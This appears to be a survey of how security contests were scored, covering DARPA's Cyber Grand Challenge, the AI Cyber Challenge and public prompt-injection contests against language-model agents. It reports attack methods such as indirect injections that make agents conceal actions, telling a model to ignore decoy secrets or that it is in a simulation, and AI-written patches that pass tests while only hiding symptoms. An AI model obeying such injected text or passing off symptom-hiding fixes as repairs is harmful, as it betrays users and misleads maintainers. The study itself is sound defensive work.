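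- If the organisers added entrants' attacks to the reference attacks, sock puppets could submit only those that their owner already knew how to stop. The organisers therefore kept the two sets apart.
- If a patch earned more for each attack it stopped, sock puppets could include a keyword in their attacks, and their owner's patch could reject any input containing it. The organisers therefore made $C$ all or nothing.

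The keyword works like the passwords by which Southampton's programs recognised one another. Suppose a program has one reference attack, and a cheat's 99 sock puppets each submit an attack containing the keyword. If security were the share of attacks stopped, the cheat would score 99% without repairing anything. Under the qualifier's rules it scores zero, because it has stopped no reference attack and its sock puppets cannot influence which attacks are used as references. Sock puppets could still take away an honest rival's $C$, but only with an attack that defeated the rival's patch, and the rival's security would fall by at most half a point.

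The draft rules of early 2014 did not yet include the requirement to stop at least one reference attack, and the security score never fell below 1. A system that returned every program unrepaired but submitted a working attack would have scored 1 × 1 × 2 = 2, the same as a system with perfect repairs and no attack.

This protection made the scoring less complete. In a practice event, some programs contained flaws that no reference attack covered, so repairing one of them could improve only $C$. Entrants asked why the scoring team couldn't add the missing attacks, and DARPA replied that this would let sock puppets choose the attacks.

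The organisers also took steps to show that they weren't cheating. They left five diagnostic programs out of the qualifier's ranking, and proved they had chosen these in advance by publishing an encrypted list before the event and the key afterwards. For the final, they derived the random numbers from phrases supplied by all seven teams and by DARPA. DARPA had to publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its phrase a week before the teams' deadline, so it could not change the phrase after seeing theirs.

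### The final's rules

The final had 96 rounds, usually with 15 challenge sets in play at a time. A challenge set is one or more programs that together provide a service. Every system started with identical copies and could send the organisers patches for its own copies and attacks on its rivals' copies. A patch took the service offline for one round. During that round the service scored zero, and rivals could download the patch and study it.

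There were no reference attacks. Price and colleagues expected systems to keep changing their programs in response to attacks, and thought that reference attacks would rarely work after the first round. Security was therefore 2 if no rival's attack succeeded in that round and 1 if any did. Evaluation rose with the number of rivals, $x$, that a system attacked successfully:

$$\text{evaluation} = 1 + \frac{x}{6}.$$

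The table compares four simple strategies. It assumes that patches and attacks work perfectly, ignores the round lost to patching, and simplifies the final to two entrants, one of which does nothing.

| Strategy | Score in the qualifier | Score in the final | Idle rival's score in the final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 1 × 2 × 2 = 4 | 1 × 2 × 2 = 4 | 1 |
| Defence only | 1 × 2 × 1 = 2 | 1 × 2 × 1 = 2 | 2 |
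| Offence only | 1 × 0 × 2 = 0 | 1 × 2 × 2 = 4 | 1 |
| Do nothing | 1 × 0 × 1 = 0 | 1 × 2 × 1 = 2 | 2 |

A system that did nothing scored zero in the qualifier, but in the final it earned half the maximum score when no rival successfully attacked it and a quarter when one did. The public record of the final, Lunge Technology's *Scores as of this round*, multiplies scores by 100, so a challenge set was worth up to 400 points a round.

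### How a system that did nothing could have come third

The winner, Mayhem, stopped working properly partway through the final. This led fuzyll (2016), a blogger who had played a small part in an employer's entry before the qualifier, to calculate what a system that never did anything would have scored. Using DARPA's data, fuzyll awarded the idle system 100 points for each challenge set in each round where any attack on it had succeeded against anyone, and 200 points otherwise. *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (Team Shellphish, 2017) includes a similar but more pessimistic calculation, which assumes that once an attack on a challenge set had succeeded, it would succeed against the idle system in every later round.

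| System | Points |
|---|---|
| Mayhem (ForAllSecure) | 270,042 |
| Xandra (TECHx) | 262,036 |
| *Idle system, fuzyll's estimate* | *258,500* |
| *Idle system, Shellphish's estimate* | *255,678* |
| Mechanical Phish (Shellphish) | 254,452 |
| Rubeus (DeepRed) | 251,759 |
| Galactica (CodeJitsu) | 247,534 |
| Jima (CSDS) | 246,437 |
| Crspy (Disekt) | 236,248 |

By both estimates, an idle system would have come third and won $750,000. The maximum possible score was 568,800. At 400 points each, that makes 1,422 chances to score, one for each challenge set in each round. The idle system's 258,500 points imply that attacks succeeded in only 259 of these, or 18%.

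Adding up fuzyll's round-by-round figures also shows that Mayhem built its winning lead in the first third of the contest. It was 11,701 points ahead of the idle system after 30 rounds and 11,542 ahead at the end. In 24 consecutive rounds near the end, it scored exactly what the idle system would have scored, but it kept its lead because doing nothing lost it so few points.

fuzyll gives two caveats. The calculation trusts the organisers' scores for each round, and some attacks may have failed only because all the real entrants had patched their programs. Those attacks would have worked against an idle system and lowered its score. Team Shellphish consider the second problem minor because ForAllSecure patched only ten programs, which left attackers at least one unpatched target in most cases.

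Both analyses also overlook that an idle eighth entrant would have been an easy target, which would have raised its rivals' evaluation scores. An attack that worked against three of six rivals gave an evaluation of 1.50, while one that worked against four of seven would have given 1.57, or about 14 more points a round for a secure service. Mechanical Phish attacked successfully more often than any other system, and by Shellphish's estimate it was only 1,226 points behind the idle system, so these extra points might have put it ahead. It is safer to conclude that an idle system would have finished near the middle of the field or above it.

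### When patching paid

Attacks rarely succeeded, so patching was a poor way to gain points. A system with no attack of its own earns 200 points a round from a service that nobody can attack, and it loses those points in the round when it patches the service. The patch then gains 100 points in each round in which it stops an attack, so patching in advance produces a net gain only if the patch stops attacks in at least three rounds. Once an attack is succeeding, the round lost to patching is worth only 100 points, and a good patch recovers them in the next round.

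Price and colleagues report that entrants proved only 20 of the 82 challenge sets vulnerable. They conclude that the best strategy would have been to patch only after a successful attack. But this was hard, since systems had to work out for themselves whether an attack had succeeded. The organisers told them when a program crashed, but Team Shellphish found that crashes weren't a reliable sign of an attack.

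Shellphish had expected attacks to succeed on about 70% of challenge sets, judging from the qualifier and from practice. Mechanical Phish therefore patched almost everything once. It produced patches for 78 of the 82 challenge sets, withdrew 17 because they broke the program or slowed it too much, and lost about 17,000 points while its services were down. Team Shellphish recalculated its score under two other strategies:

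| Mechanical Phish's strategy | Points | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Patch everything (what it did) | 254,452 | 3rd |
| Never patch | 267,065 | 2nd |
| Patch after launching its own attack | 271,506 | 1st |

The third strategy is based on the idea that rivals can copy an attack once they have seen it. It would have put Mechanical Phish narrowly ahead of Mayhem with the same patches and attacks.

These recalculations assume that the other six systems would have behaved exactly as they did. Even so, they show that the ranking was a poor measure of technical ability. Mechanical Phish successfully attacked the most challenge sets (15) and lost the fewest to rivals (12). It came third because its designers overestimated everyone's ability to attack and so had it patch everything, which might have been the right choice against stronger attackers.

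### Testing the scoring rule in advance

Price and colleagues advise organisers to test a scoring rule with imaginary teams that do nothing, only defend, only attack, or mix the two. Their own tests led them to make several changes, including the penalty for replacing a service. Their published example for the final shows an idle system earning half the maximum, so they could see that possibility from the formula, but they could not use it to predict how often attacks would succeed.

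An idle system's score depends heavily on how often attacks succeed. If attacks succeed in a fraction $q$ of cases, the system averages $200 - 100q$ points for each challenge set in each round. At the actual rate of 18%, it totalled 258,500 points. At 70%, it would have totalled about 185,000, far below the lowest real score. Organisers who test stock strategies should therefore try them against weak opponents as well as strong ones.

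Shostack + Friends Blog's *Cyber Grand Shellphish* argues that DARPA shouldn't be judged by the result, because it depended on the scores teams happened to achieve and was hard to foresee. This is fair for the exact ranking. *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019), a survey of ways to measure cyber defence, treats the result as a warning that reducing security to one number can encourage bad security. But it also allows that the score may have been right, since automated patches may have harmed availability so much that leaving programs alone was better. The survey tests its own scoring model by simulating various strategies, including an unrealistic one meant to game it.

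fuzyll also defends the final's design. Generic protections against attack already existed, and DARPA wanted systems that understood each flaw well enough to prove it and repair it precisely. Without reference attacks, fuzyll argues, only systems with both a patch and a proof would score consistently, and the high score for doing nothing reflects how difficult the task was and how unfinished the systems were. The difficulty is real, but the argument about consistency doesn't fit the scores well. A system with neither a patch nor a proof would have averaged 182 points per challenge set per round, more than five of the seven finalists managed.

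Keeping reference attacks alongside rivals' attacks would have solved much of this problem. The organisers dropped them because they would stop working once a system changed its programs. An idle system never changes its programs, so reference attacks would have worked against it in every round and left it with 142,200 points. The real entrants would have lost points too, especially Mayhem, so we can't tell from this calculation who would have won. Price and colleagues themselves write that reference attacks might have encouraged more defence in the final and shown more clearly how well the systems could patch.

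### Slowdowns, decoys and back doors

Entrants also found ways to gain points that the organisers had not planned for. One team's attacks, after scoring, left the victim's computer running an endless loop. All of a team's services shared one computer, so the loop could slow services unrelated to the attack and reduce their availability. The organisers had limited the number of attacks to stop teams from flooding one another with traffic, but one successful attack was enough to start the loop. Price and colleagues did not analyse whether the loop changed anyone's score.

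Failed attacks carried no penalty, and a system could launch each attack up to ten times a round. Some systems therefore launched general-purpose attacks when they had nothing better. One system guessed the secret data that attackers were supposed to extract from memory, and it guessed correctly once. But at least twice it replaced a working attack with guesses that failed. Failed attacks still gave rivals more traffic to analyse and could hide a real attack.

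Each system received a copy of the traffic sent to its own services. Wiens (2017) points out in *CGC Wrapup Video* that a system could replay this traffic to find a rival's successful attack and then use that attack itself. Rubeus made its published patches less useful to rivals by adding a decoy, an obvious flaw that appeared exploitable on ordinary analysis computers but could not be reached on the computers used in the final. Wiens reports that other teams repeatedly fell for it.

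Several teams also hid back doors in their patches in case a rival copied one and ran it. Nobody did, so the back doors were never used, although they may have discouraged copying. The organisers had published patches so that rivals could look for new flaws in them, but Price and colleagues found no evidence that anyone successfully attacked a flaw accidentally introduced by a patch. One reason, according to Team Shellphish, is that patches could contain code designed to crash or overload analysis tools. Shellphish did not dare to run its most thorough analysis on rivals' patches, and knew of no team that did.

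The last trick was to delete padding that the organisers had added to every program. They wanted each patch to repair a particular flaw, so they penalised the use of memory and computing time to discourage generic defences, which protect a whole program without identifying the flaw. But the programs were so small that even a modest repair could look like a large increase in resource use. To compensate, the organisers added an embedded document and a calculation that checked it, neither of which the program needed to work. Teams discovered during testing that they could delete both, and they used the space and time they saved for generic defences. Many of the resulting programs used fewer resources than the originals.

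A real company's software seldom contains useless padding that can be traded for protection, so that trick has little value outside the contest. Decoys and attacks that overload shared computers, however, also occur on real networks. One team asked for separate network filters because a single overloaded filter had slowed all its services. DARPA refused because it considered shared computers and heavy loads part of defending a real network.

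### Measurements that varied between teams

Because availability multiplied every other score, small errors in measuring it could affect the ranking. All systems began with identical programs and could not patch them in the first round, so their availability in that round should have been the same. Team Shellphish found that it averaged from 0.9824 for Shellphish, the unluckiest team, to 0.9985 for the luckiest. If that difference persisted throughout the contest, swapping the two teams' luck would have changed the difference between their scores by about 3.2%. By this estimate, the error could not have cost Mayhem its victory, but it could have changed the order below it, where second and third place were 2.9% apart.

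Another problem arose when Mechanical Phish patched one program in round 39 and the measured performance of its other patched programs dropped sharply. It withdrew those patches and lost further rounds to downtime. In fuzyll's table, its score falls from 2,792 points in round 39 to 1,048 in round 40. Team Shellphish call this "cross-talk" in the scoring and heard of similar trouble from two other teams. Price and colleagues describe an unnamed team that withdrew good patches for much the same reason, but they attribute the problem to one of the team's own programs, which placed heavy demands on the shared computer. The explanations are compatible, because one program can slow others on the same computer without the scores showing which program is responsible.

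The organisers tried to make scores reproducible, so that the same round with the same inputs would give the same result. They controlled the random numbers that programs received and tried to limit differences caused by scheduling and the network. Elapsed time was especially hard to measure consistently, because a short task can take noticeably longer if the operating system interrupts it. They got repeatable results only after moving all their equipment to a different operating system and tuning it carefully. They advise avoiding elapsed time as a metric and limiting the effect on the score of any measurement that still varies too much.

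### Why hidden metrics misled honest entrants

DARPA published the main scoring formula in March 2014, after inviting comments, but kept the measurement code secret. It said no available technology could guarantee the integrity of that code if competitors could examine it. For the qualifier, DARPA released the curves that converted extra memory and time into lost points. For the final, it told entrants only how much extra they could use without penalty, and let them learn the rest in practice games against a "sparring partner".

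These games were a poor substitute. Team Shellphish write that the games came without warning and generally lasted about 30 minutes, or five rounds. According to DARPA's *Event FAQ*, an error also affected the performance values that systems received during trials in March 2016. DARPA's guide to estimating performance at home, *Scoring a Challenge Binary Set*, warned that the official measurements were more precise. It also said that the organisers would compare each patched program with a version already patched, while entrants could compare theirs only with the unpatched original.

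An honest entrant needs this information to choose between repairs. Suppose one patch slows a program by 6% and another slows it by 15% but blocks more attacks. Whether the second is worth using depends on how many points the extra slowdown loses. Without it, a system may pick the wrong patch or not patch at all. Shellphish found its own measurements so unreliable that it stopped testing the performance of its patches. Most teams also avoided network filters, which could have blocked attacks before they reached a program, because they could not predict how many points the delay would lose them.

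Finding a loophole takes much less information. To benefit from deleting the padding, a team only had to try it in practice and see that its score did not fall. Secrecy therefore did little to stop that trick, but it hindered teams trying to make sensible trade-offs. Price and colleagues acknowledge that they withheld details partly to prevent gaming, and that this led some competitors to model the metrics incorrectly. They now recommend telling entrants exactly what the organisers will measure.

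Organisers can follow this advice and still keep new programs and reference attacks secret until the contest, as they must with any held-out scenario. For example, they can explain how they measure memory use without revealing which programs they will measure. They also need to put the explanation where people will find it. fuzyll reported that the final's broadcast showed two contradictory formulas and that no official document explained how the components worked, although DARPA's FAQ had contained the explanation for more than two years.

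### What carried over to other contests and software

Doing nothing scored well under the rules of the final but earned zero under those of the qualifier. The advice to patch only after an attack is unlikely to hold against attackers who succeed more often. It also depends on a rule that took a service offline for a full round after every patch, however small the repair.

Legitimate Business Syndicate, which organised the hacking contest at the DEF CON conference, used the Cyber Grand Challenge format for its 2016 contest so that the winning system could compete against human teams. Like the automated systems, the human teams had to publish their patches and accept a round of downtime for each one. Legitimate Business Syndicate expected technology from the Cyber Grand Challenge to become a permanent part of such contests.

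There is some evidence that the systems were already faster than people at certain tasks. *DARPA CGC Recap* (2017), a message on a security mailing list, describes an exchange in the final that ended when the defender blocked an attack with a simple network filter. The whole exchange took less time than even very good human attackers would have needed to find the flaw with unfamiliar tools. However, this is one selected episode, on software built for the contest.

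The contest left open whether the systems could protect ordinary software. DECREE offered programs only seven basic operations and no way to store files, and many members of Shellphish thought this simplicity did more than anything else to make the contest possible. Shellphish released all of Mechanical Phish, including the program analysis tool angr and several components that can find and repair flaws outside the contest. DARPA's successor contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, moved to real software, and its scoring guide (AIxCC, 2025) prohibits gaming the scoring algorithm.

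## The AI Cyber Challenge, 2023 to 2025: testing on real software

DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, a US government health research agency. Entrants' systems had to find and repair flaws in real open-source projects, such as the download tool curl and the network analyser Wireshark, whereas the Cyber Grand Challenge used small programs written for the contest. Unlike the systems in that earlier contest, they did not attack one another. Entrants could also use large language models.

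The fullest account is *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026). Zhang's group includes members of the winning team and staff of Kudu Dynamics, which helped run the contest, so the group had unusually good access to the data but was not independent. The paper reports that 42 teams competed in the 2024 semifinal and seven advanced. In the 2025 final, the seven systems ran for about 143 hours without human intervention. Each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. The organisers scored 48 challenge projects, based on 24 pieces of software that ranged from 16,000 to 4.9 million lines of code. They had planted 63 flaws in 40 of these projects. In the other eight, systems could score only by finding real, previously unreported flaws.

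### Points for saving a maintainer's time

The challenges imitated the work of a maintainer, the person who looks after an open-source project. In some, a system searched a whole project, as a maintainer might before a release. In others, it checked whether a proposed change introduced or exposed a flaw. DARPA's *AFC Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) sets out four ways to score:

- An input that reliably crashed the program, which proved that a flaw existed, earned up to 2 points.
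- A patch that removed a flaw and passed the project's functional tests earned up to 6.
- A correct judgement on whether someone else's security alert was genuine earned up to 1.
- A bundle, which told the maintainer which of these items concerned the same flaw, earned up to 7 if it was right and lost the same amount if it was wrong.

The first three lost value steadily over time, down to half at the deadline.

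Wrong reports waste a maintainer's time, so DARPA multiplied a system's points on each challenge by an accuracy multiplier. If $r$ is the share of its submissions on that challenge that were accurate, then

$$\text{multiplier} = 1 - (1 - r)^4.$$

A system loses 0.01% of its points at 90% accuracy, 6.25% at 50%, and 12.96% at 40%. The last two figures match the reductions of 6% and 13% that Zhang and colleagues report.

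For example, a system that immediately proves one flaw, patches it and bundles the proof with the patch has made three accurate submissions and earned 2 + 6 + 4 = 12 points. The table shows how many of those points it keeps if it also submits patches that fix nothing.

| Useless patches | Accuracy | Multiplier | Points kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.000 | 12.0 |
| 1 | 75% | 0.996 | 11.95 |
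| 3 | 50% | 0.938 | 11.25 |
| 9 | 25% | 0.684 | 8.2 |
| 27 | 10% | 0.344 | 4.1 |

DARPA wanted the multiplier to cancel anything a system could gain by brute force, but it only partly did. A system with 12 points and no errors can raise its expected score by submitting a speculative patch for a second flaw if the patch has even a 1% chance of working. After nine useless patches, when a real maintainer would probably have stopped reading the system's submissions, another patch needs only about a 7% chance of working to be worth submitting.

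The multiplier still decided second place. Before the penalty, Theori had 227.0 points and Trail of Bits had 220.0; both are security companies. Theori lost 16.3 points and Trail of Bits lost 0.6, so Trail of Bits finished ahead by 219.4 to 210.7. Second prize was $3 million and third was $1.5 million. Only 32% of Theori's patches counted as accurate, but it lost only 7% of its points because its errors were concentrated in a few challenges and the multiplier applied to each challenge separately.

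### Flaws that models could not have memorised

A language model's training data may include a published flaw and its fix. The organisers therefore wrote most of the planted flaws by hand, modelling them on past ones. DARPA had already promised in its *AIxCC Semifinal Competition (ASC) Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2024) that fewer than a third of the planted flaws would be based on existing ones. It also kept the choice of projects secret until the final began.

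This made some of the flaws less realistic. In *AIxCC curl details* (2025), curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, examined the six planted in his project. Three were nearly identical errors in code for network protocols that the organisers had invented. Stenberg thought that many current tools could find such simple flaws, and asked why the organisers hadn't reinserted old flaws from curl's own history. The language models might have memorised those, which is a good reason not to use them. The planted flaws were also harder to reach than they looked, since every finalist missed the same two. To trigger those two, a system had to construct an input that would survive encryption or similar calculations, and the language models kept getting the calculations wrong.

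Planting flaws in public software also creates a shortcut, because an entrant can compare the contest's version with the original to see what changed. DARPA banned this in the final, along with models trained to act as lookup tables of projects and their flaws, and attempts to recognise the organisers' coding style. Some planted flaws were easy to repair because they were back doors marked with the word "flag", as in hacking contests, and a system only had to delete them. Ordinary software is unlikely to contain back doors marked this way.

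### Patches that pass every test and are still wrong

In the semifinal, a system could submit a patch only for a flaw that it had itself proved. This penalised systems that were good at repairing flaws but poor at finding them. For the final, DARPA accepted patches without proof and tested each one against the crashing inputs that all the teams and the organisers had produced for that flaw. A patch scored nothing if even one of those inputs still caused a crash. Trail of Bits' *Kicking off AIxCC's Finals with Buttercup* (2025) explains that this rule favoured patches that removed the cause of a flaw over those that only filtered out one input. Accepting patches without proof mattered in at least one project, where three systems repaired flaws they had never triggered. The same mistake appeared in five places, so a system that had found it once could correct the others.

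Testing a patch with more crashing inputs can expose an incomplete repair, but not whether the program still does its job properly. Zhang and colleagues used the planted flaws to test Claude Code, a general coding agent made by Anthropic, and MultiRetrieval, one of the patching agents inside the winning system. They then read every patch that had passed all the automatic checks and found that 20 of Claude Code's 53 (38%) and 26 of MultiRetrieval's 57 (46%) were wrong.

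Some of these patches hid the symptom. For example, an agent might limit the number of repetitions in an endless loop without correcting the error that kept it running. Others damaged the program in ways the functional tests did not cover. One patch to an image library stopped the crash but produced the wrong colours at the edges of pictures. Another patch stopped a crash by deleting an instruction that released memory, which caused a memory leak.

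The best finalists seem to have done better. By the contest's count, 16% of the patches from Team Atlanta, the winner, were inaccurate, as were 21% of those from Trail of Bits. Shellphish had no inaccurate patches, which Zhang and colleagues attribute partly to strict filtering and partly to which flaws it patched. Of Theori's patches, 68% were inaccurate, as were 77% of Fuzzing Brain's.

However, these rates are not strictly comparable with the 38% and 46%. The contest counted a redundant patch as inaccurate even if it worked, and ignored patches that failed the functional tests, because maintainers expect some trial and error there. A patch with a subtle fault that no test detected could also count as accurate. Still, the more accurate systems tended to take extra precautions, such as testing a patch against several crashing inputs or asking a language model to criticise it.

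The scores for judging security alerts were also less informative than they might seem, because eight of the 13 alerts were genuine and a system that called every alert genuine would have got eight right. Shellphish got nine right and 42-b3yond-6ug got ten.

### Reliability decided most of the ranking

| Team | Points for finding flaws | Points for patches | Points lost to inaccuracy | Final score |
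|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 79.6 | 171.0 | 0.4 | 392.8 |
| Trail of Bits | 52.4 | 100.9 | 0.6 | 219.4 |
| Theori | 54.3 | 101.6 | 16.3 | 210.7 |
| Fuzzing Brain | 52.3 | 68.8 | 13.5 | 153.7 |
| Shellphish | 47.8 | 54.3 | 0.1 | 135.9 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 70.1 | 14.2 | 0.3 | 105.0 |
| Lacrosse | 1.5 | 4.9 | 1.1 | 9.6 |

The final scores also include points for bundles and for judging alerts. Team Atlanta won by almost 80%, but Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gaps between teams to how reliably their systems kept running. Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive early on and then almost stopped scoring, probably because a Wireshark challenge needed about a terabyte of disk space, which could crash a system that did not manage its storage carefully. The computer that assigned Lacrosse's tasks ran out of memory and never recovered. 42-b3yond-6ug earned more points for finding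 flaws than any team except Team Atlanta, but it lost most of its patch points because of a bug in how it submitted patches. Even Team Atlanta's system failed silently on every challenge from one Java project.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the finalists with simple baselines and concluded that standard techniques, applied reliably, would have placed in the top three. The comparison favours the baselines, since they ran under laboratory conditions and didn't have to handle dozens of challenges at once. But nine flaws went unpatched by every finalist even though at least one of the two patching tools could repair each of them in the laboratory. This also suggests that the finalists lost many points for reasons other than a lack of ability.

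The contest provides good evidence that language models help to find flaws. The standard way to find crashes is fuzzing, in which a program tries huge numbers of altered inputs. The finalists found 22 planted flaws that fuzzing alone had missed, often because the input had to follow a complicated format or satisfy a condition that random changes would almost never meet. Fuzzing Brain, which added only language models to ordinary fuzzing, found several of these. However, the contest's ranking is weak evidence of which team used language models best.

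### Rehearsals and incomplete logs

Rehearsals probably prevented further failures. The organisers tested their own equipment from January to March 2025 and then scheduled three unscored rounds, in April, May and June, with more challenges and larger budgets each time. As in the final, teams had no access to their systems during a round. Afterwards they received the data from their own systems and could make repairs. Zhang and colleagues write that both the organisers and the teams found problems that would otherwise have caused failures in the final. Since several systems still broke down under the final's workload, organisers would do well to make the last rehearsal as demanding as the contest.

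The exact reason each system broke down is hard to determine. DARPA required systems to log a minimum of information, including how they used language models, and let teams choose what else to record. The logs served mainly to monitor and score the contest while it was running. When Zhang and colleagues later tried to explain the failures, they often had to settle for the most likely hypothesis. They recommend that future organisers design logs for later analysis from the start, and enter baseline systems to show how much the entrants' own techniques add.

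A student hacking contest at the annual Cyber Security Awareness Week had stricter scoring rules. According to *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (Xi, Shao and colleagues, 2026), teams earned points for a solution only if they also submitted their complete conversation with the language model or an unaltered record of the agent's actions. The judges gave no points if the record contained the right answer but didn't show how the team had reached it.

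### Use outside the contest

Together, the finalists found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, teams found 37% and patched 25%. The projects and rules changed between the rounds, so this is only a rough measure of progress, but it suggests that success rates from any one year soon go out of date.

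The strongest evidence of transfer is that the systems found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA initially counted 18. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 in ten projects, and the systems patched 12 of those flaws. Every finalist found at least one. Neither the organisers' writing style nor memorised answers can explain these discoveries. However, the flaws are all of one general kind, because the contest recognised a flaw only if an input could crash the program through the organisers' test setup. A flaw that showed one user another user's files without causing a crash would not have counted.

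DARPA required all the finalists to release their systems as open source, and its contest archive includes the scoring software, so other researchers can study the systems and how DARPA scored them. DARPA and ARPA-H offered another $1.4 million to teams that built their technology into software used in critical infrastructure.

Cost is one obstacle to wider use. DARPA's announcement gives an average of about $152 per task, but its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that a task here means any successful submission, such as a crashing input or a judgement on an alert. The seven teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw that at least one of them patched. A single system would cost less per flaw, since the teams all worked on the same flaws. But the systems ran on clusters of rented computers, and many maintainers have one machine and almost no budget.

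Zhang and colleagues (2026) still treat everyday use of these systems as mostly future work. Open-source projects would need to pay for language models, agree on a standard way to connect the systems to their software, and decide how an automatic patch should reach a maintainer. A follow-up project, OSS-CRS, has begun work on this. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that future contests add a track with tight computing limits, to encourage entrants to build systems an individual developer could run.

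## Public contests to attack language-model agents, 2023 to 2026

In the AI Cyber Challenge, language models searched ordinary software for flaws. Other contests offered prizes to the public for attacking the models themselves with prompt injection. The early ones only required participants to make a chatbot print something it shouldn't. By 2025 the targets were agents with simulated tools for sending email, running commands or spending money, and attackers usually had to make the agent do something harmful.

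### Set phrases, secrets and emails

*Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023) describes a contest in which more than 2,800 participants wrote over 600,000 prompts. Participants had to make a model produce a particular phrase instead of doing an ordinary task, such as writing a story. A program could easily check for the phrase, but the phrase itself was harmless.

A 2024 contest at SaTML, a conference on secure machine learning, added defenders. Teams first built defences to stop a chatbot from revealing a secret string in its instructions (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024, *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition*). A defence could combine extra instructions, a short program that edited the chatbot's replies, and a second model that checked them. The organisers tested whether each chatbot could still answer ordinary questions, to rule out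 defences that refused every request. They accepted 44 of 72 defences.

The defenders then could not change their defences while other teams attacked them. Attackers could practise on copies that held random secrets before making a limited number of scored attempts. All three winning defences included decoys, or false secrets, but attackers noticed during practice that the decoys never changed and told the model to ignore them. They extracted a secret in only 4% of 137,063 chats, but they broke every defence at least once.

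In December 2024, Microsoft and several partners launched LLMail-Inject, a contest to attack a simulated email assistant. According to *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025), an attacker's email succeeded only if the assistant retrieved it, the defences missed it, and the assistant then sent a message with the right content to the right address. Participants knew how the defences worked in general and could try as often as they liked. In the first phase, 621 people made 370,724 attempts, and fewer than 1% succeeded.

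Evading the defences and controlling the assistant were competing goals. About 19% of the emails that the defences caught made the assistant use its email tool, compared with only 4% of those they missed. An attacker who disguises an instruction well enough to evade a detector may also hide it from the assistant.

The organisers then strengthened the defences and ran a second phase, with a blocklist that rejected close copies of earlier attacks. Nobody beat the full set of defences protecting GPT-4o-mini. The organisers changed so many things between the phases that they cannot tell which change caused the difference in results.

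### Agents with tools

The largest of these contests took place on a platform run by Gray Swan, an AI security company. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) covers a month-long contest in March and April 2025, sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. Participants attacked agents built on 22 models in 44 scenarios. In one, they had to trick an agent into opening another patient's medical records. Every model failed repeatedly, and in every scenario. Indirect attacks, hidden in material the agent read while working, succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for direct ones.

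A contest in late 2025 focused on indirect attacks. In most scenarios, the attacker also had to make the agent hide what it had done. For example, an agent checking a user's email might mark an urgent message as read and leave it out of its summary. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that all 13 models failed at least some of the time. Attacks succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

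| Contest | Attacker's goal | Participants | Attempts | Successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaTML, 2024 | Extract a secret | 65 attacking teams | 137,063 | 4.0% |
| LLMail-Inject, first phase, 2024–25 | Make an assistant send an email | 621 | 370,724 | Under 1% |
| Gray Swan, spring 2025 | Make an agent break its rules | Almost 2,000 | 1.8 million | 3.4% |
| Gray Swan, late 2025 | Cause a harmful action, usually concealed | 464 | 271,588 | 3.2% |

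Gray Swan has repeated the indirect contest with new scenarios. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. In October the company opened its largest contest so far, IPI Black, which targets the kind of agent software that companies deploy. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the contest offered $300,000 in prizes and released new scenarios weekly until 2 November. A person has to supervise each agent being tested, and Gray Swan bars anyone who ignores an agent that misbehaves. No results appear to have been published by early December.

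Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to do this work. Fooling a chatbot mostly took cleverness with words, and the best performer on the original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. Setting up an attack on an agent takes more technical skill. A low success rate in a future contest could therefore mean that the agents have improved or that fewer good attackers took part.

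### What a success rate measures

The rates in the table are not comparable across contests because the tasks and rules differed. The rate for a single contest also depends on what the successes are divided by. Dividing the successes in Gray Swan's spring contest by the attempts gives 3.4%, but *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* divides by user sessions and reports an average of 12.7%.

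Attackers can also try again. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n.$$

If every attempt on Claude Opus 4.5 had the average 0.5% chance of success, an attacker would have a 39% chance of succeeding within 100 attempts and a 92% chance within 500. In practice, the chance varied between scenarios. Participants made about 12,000 attempts across 37 scenarios, or about 324 per scenario. At a uniform 0.5% rate, they should have succeeded in about 30 scenarios, but they succeeded in 13. An owner therefore needs to know which tasks are vulnerable as well as the average rate.

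Success rates also depend on where participants spend their time. In the late-2025 contest, 50 people accounted for about 88% of the activity. Dziemian and colleagues still think the ranking of models reflects real differences, because most models faced a similar number of attackers and the order stayed largely stable throughout.

To reduce this problem, Abdelnabi and colleagues measured what share of the teams that tried each defence eventually beat it. When the task was to make GPT-4o-mini send the attacker a profit figure from another email, 60% of teams beat a text classifier, 32% beat a language model that judged each email, and 17% beat all the defences combined. Across the first phase, teams failed an average of 89 times before first beating the classifier and 506 times before first beating the language-model judge. That difference matters in a market whose operator can block a sender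 after a few suspicious messages.

### Prizes for repeated wins

Gray Swan split the $171,800 in prize money for its spring contest among several leaderboards, which rewarded the total number of successful attacks, speed, and being first to break a model. Paying for the total encourages people to keep attacking, but also to reuse one trick wherever it works.

In the late-2025 contest, one participant contributed 63 nearly identical successful attacks, telling the agent each time that it was inside a simulation. Together, the attacks worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models. The organisers learned that the weakness was widespread, but the 63 successes came from essentially one discovery.

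Gray Swan advertises that it rewards participants for finding new techniques. LLMail-Inject enforced something similar with a blocklist that rejected paraphrases of old attacks. With a blocklist, a defence can do well in the new round while still being vulnerable to an old attack, so organisers who use one should replay the old attacks separately as reference attacks.

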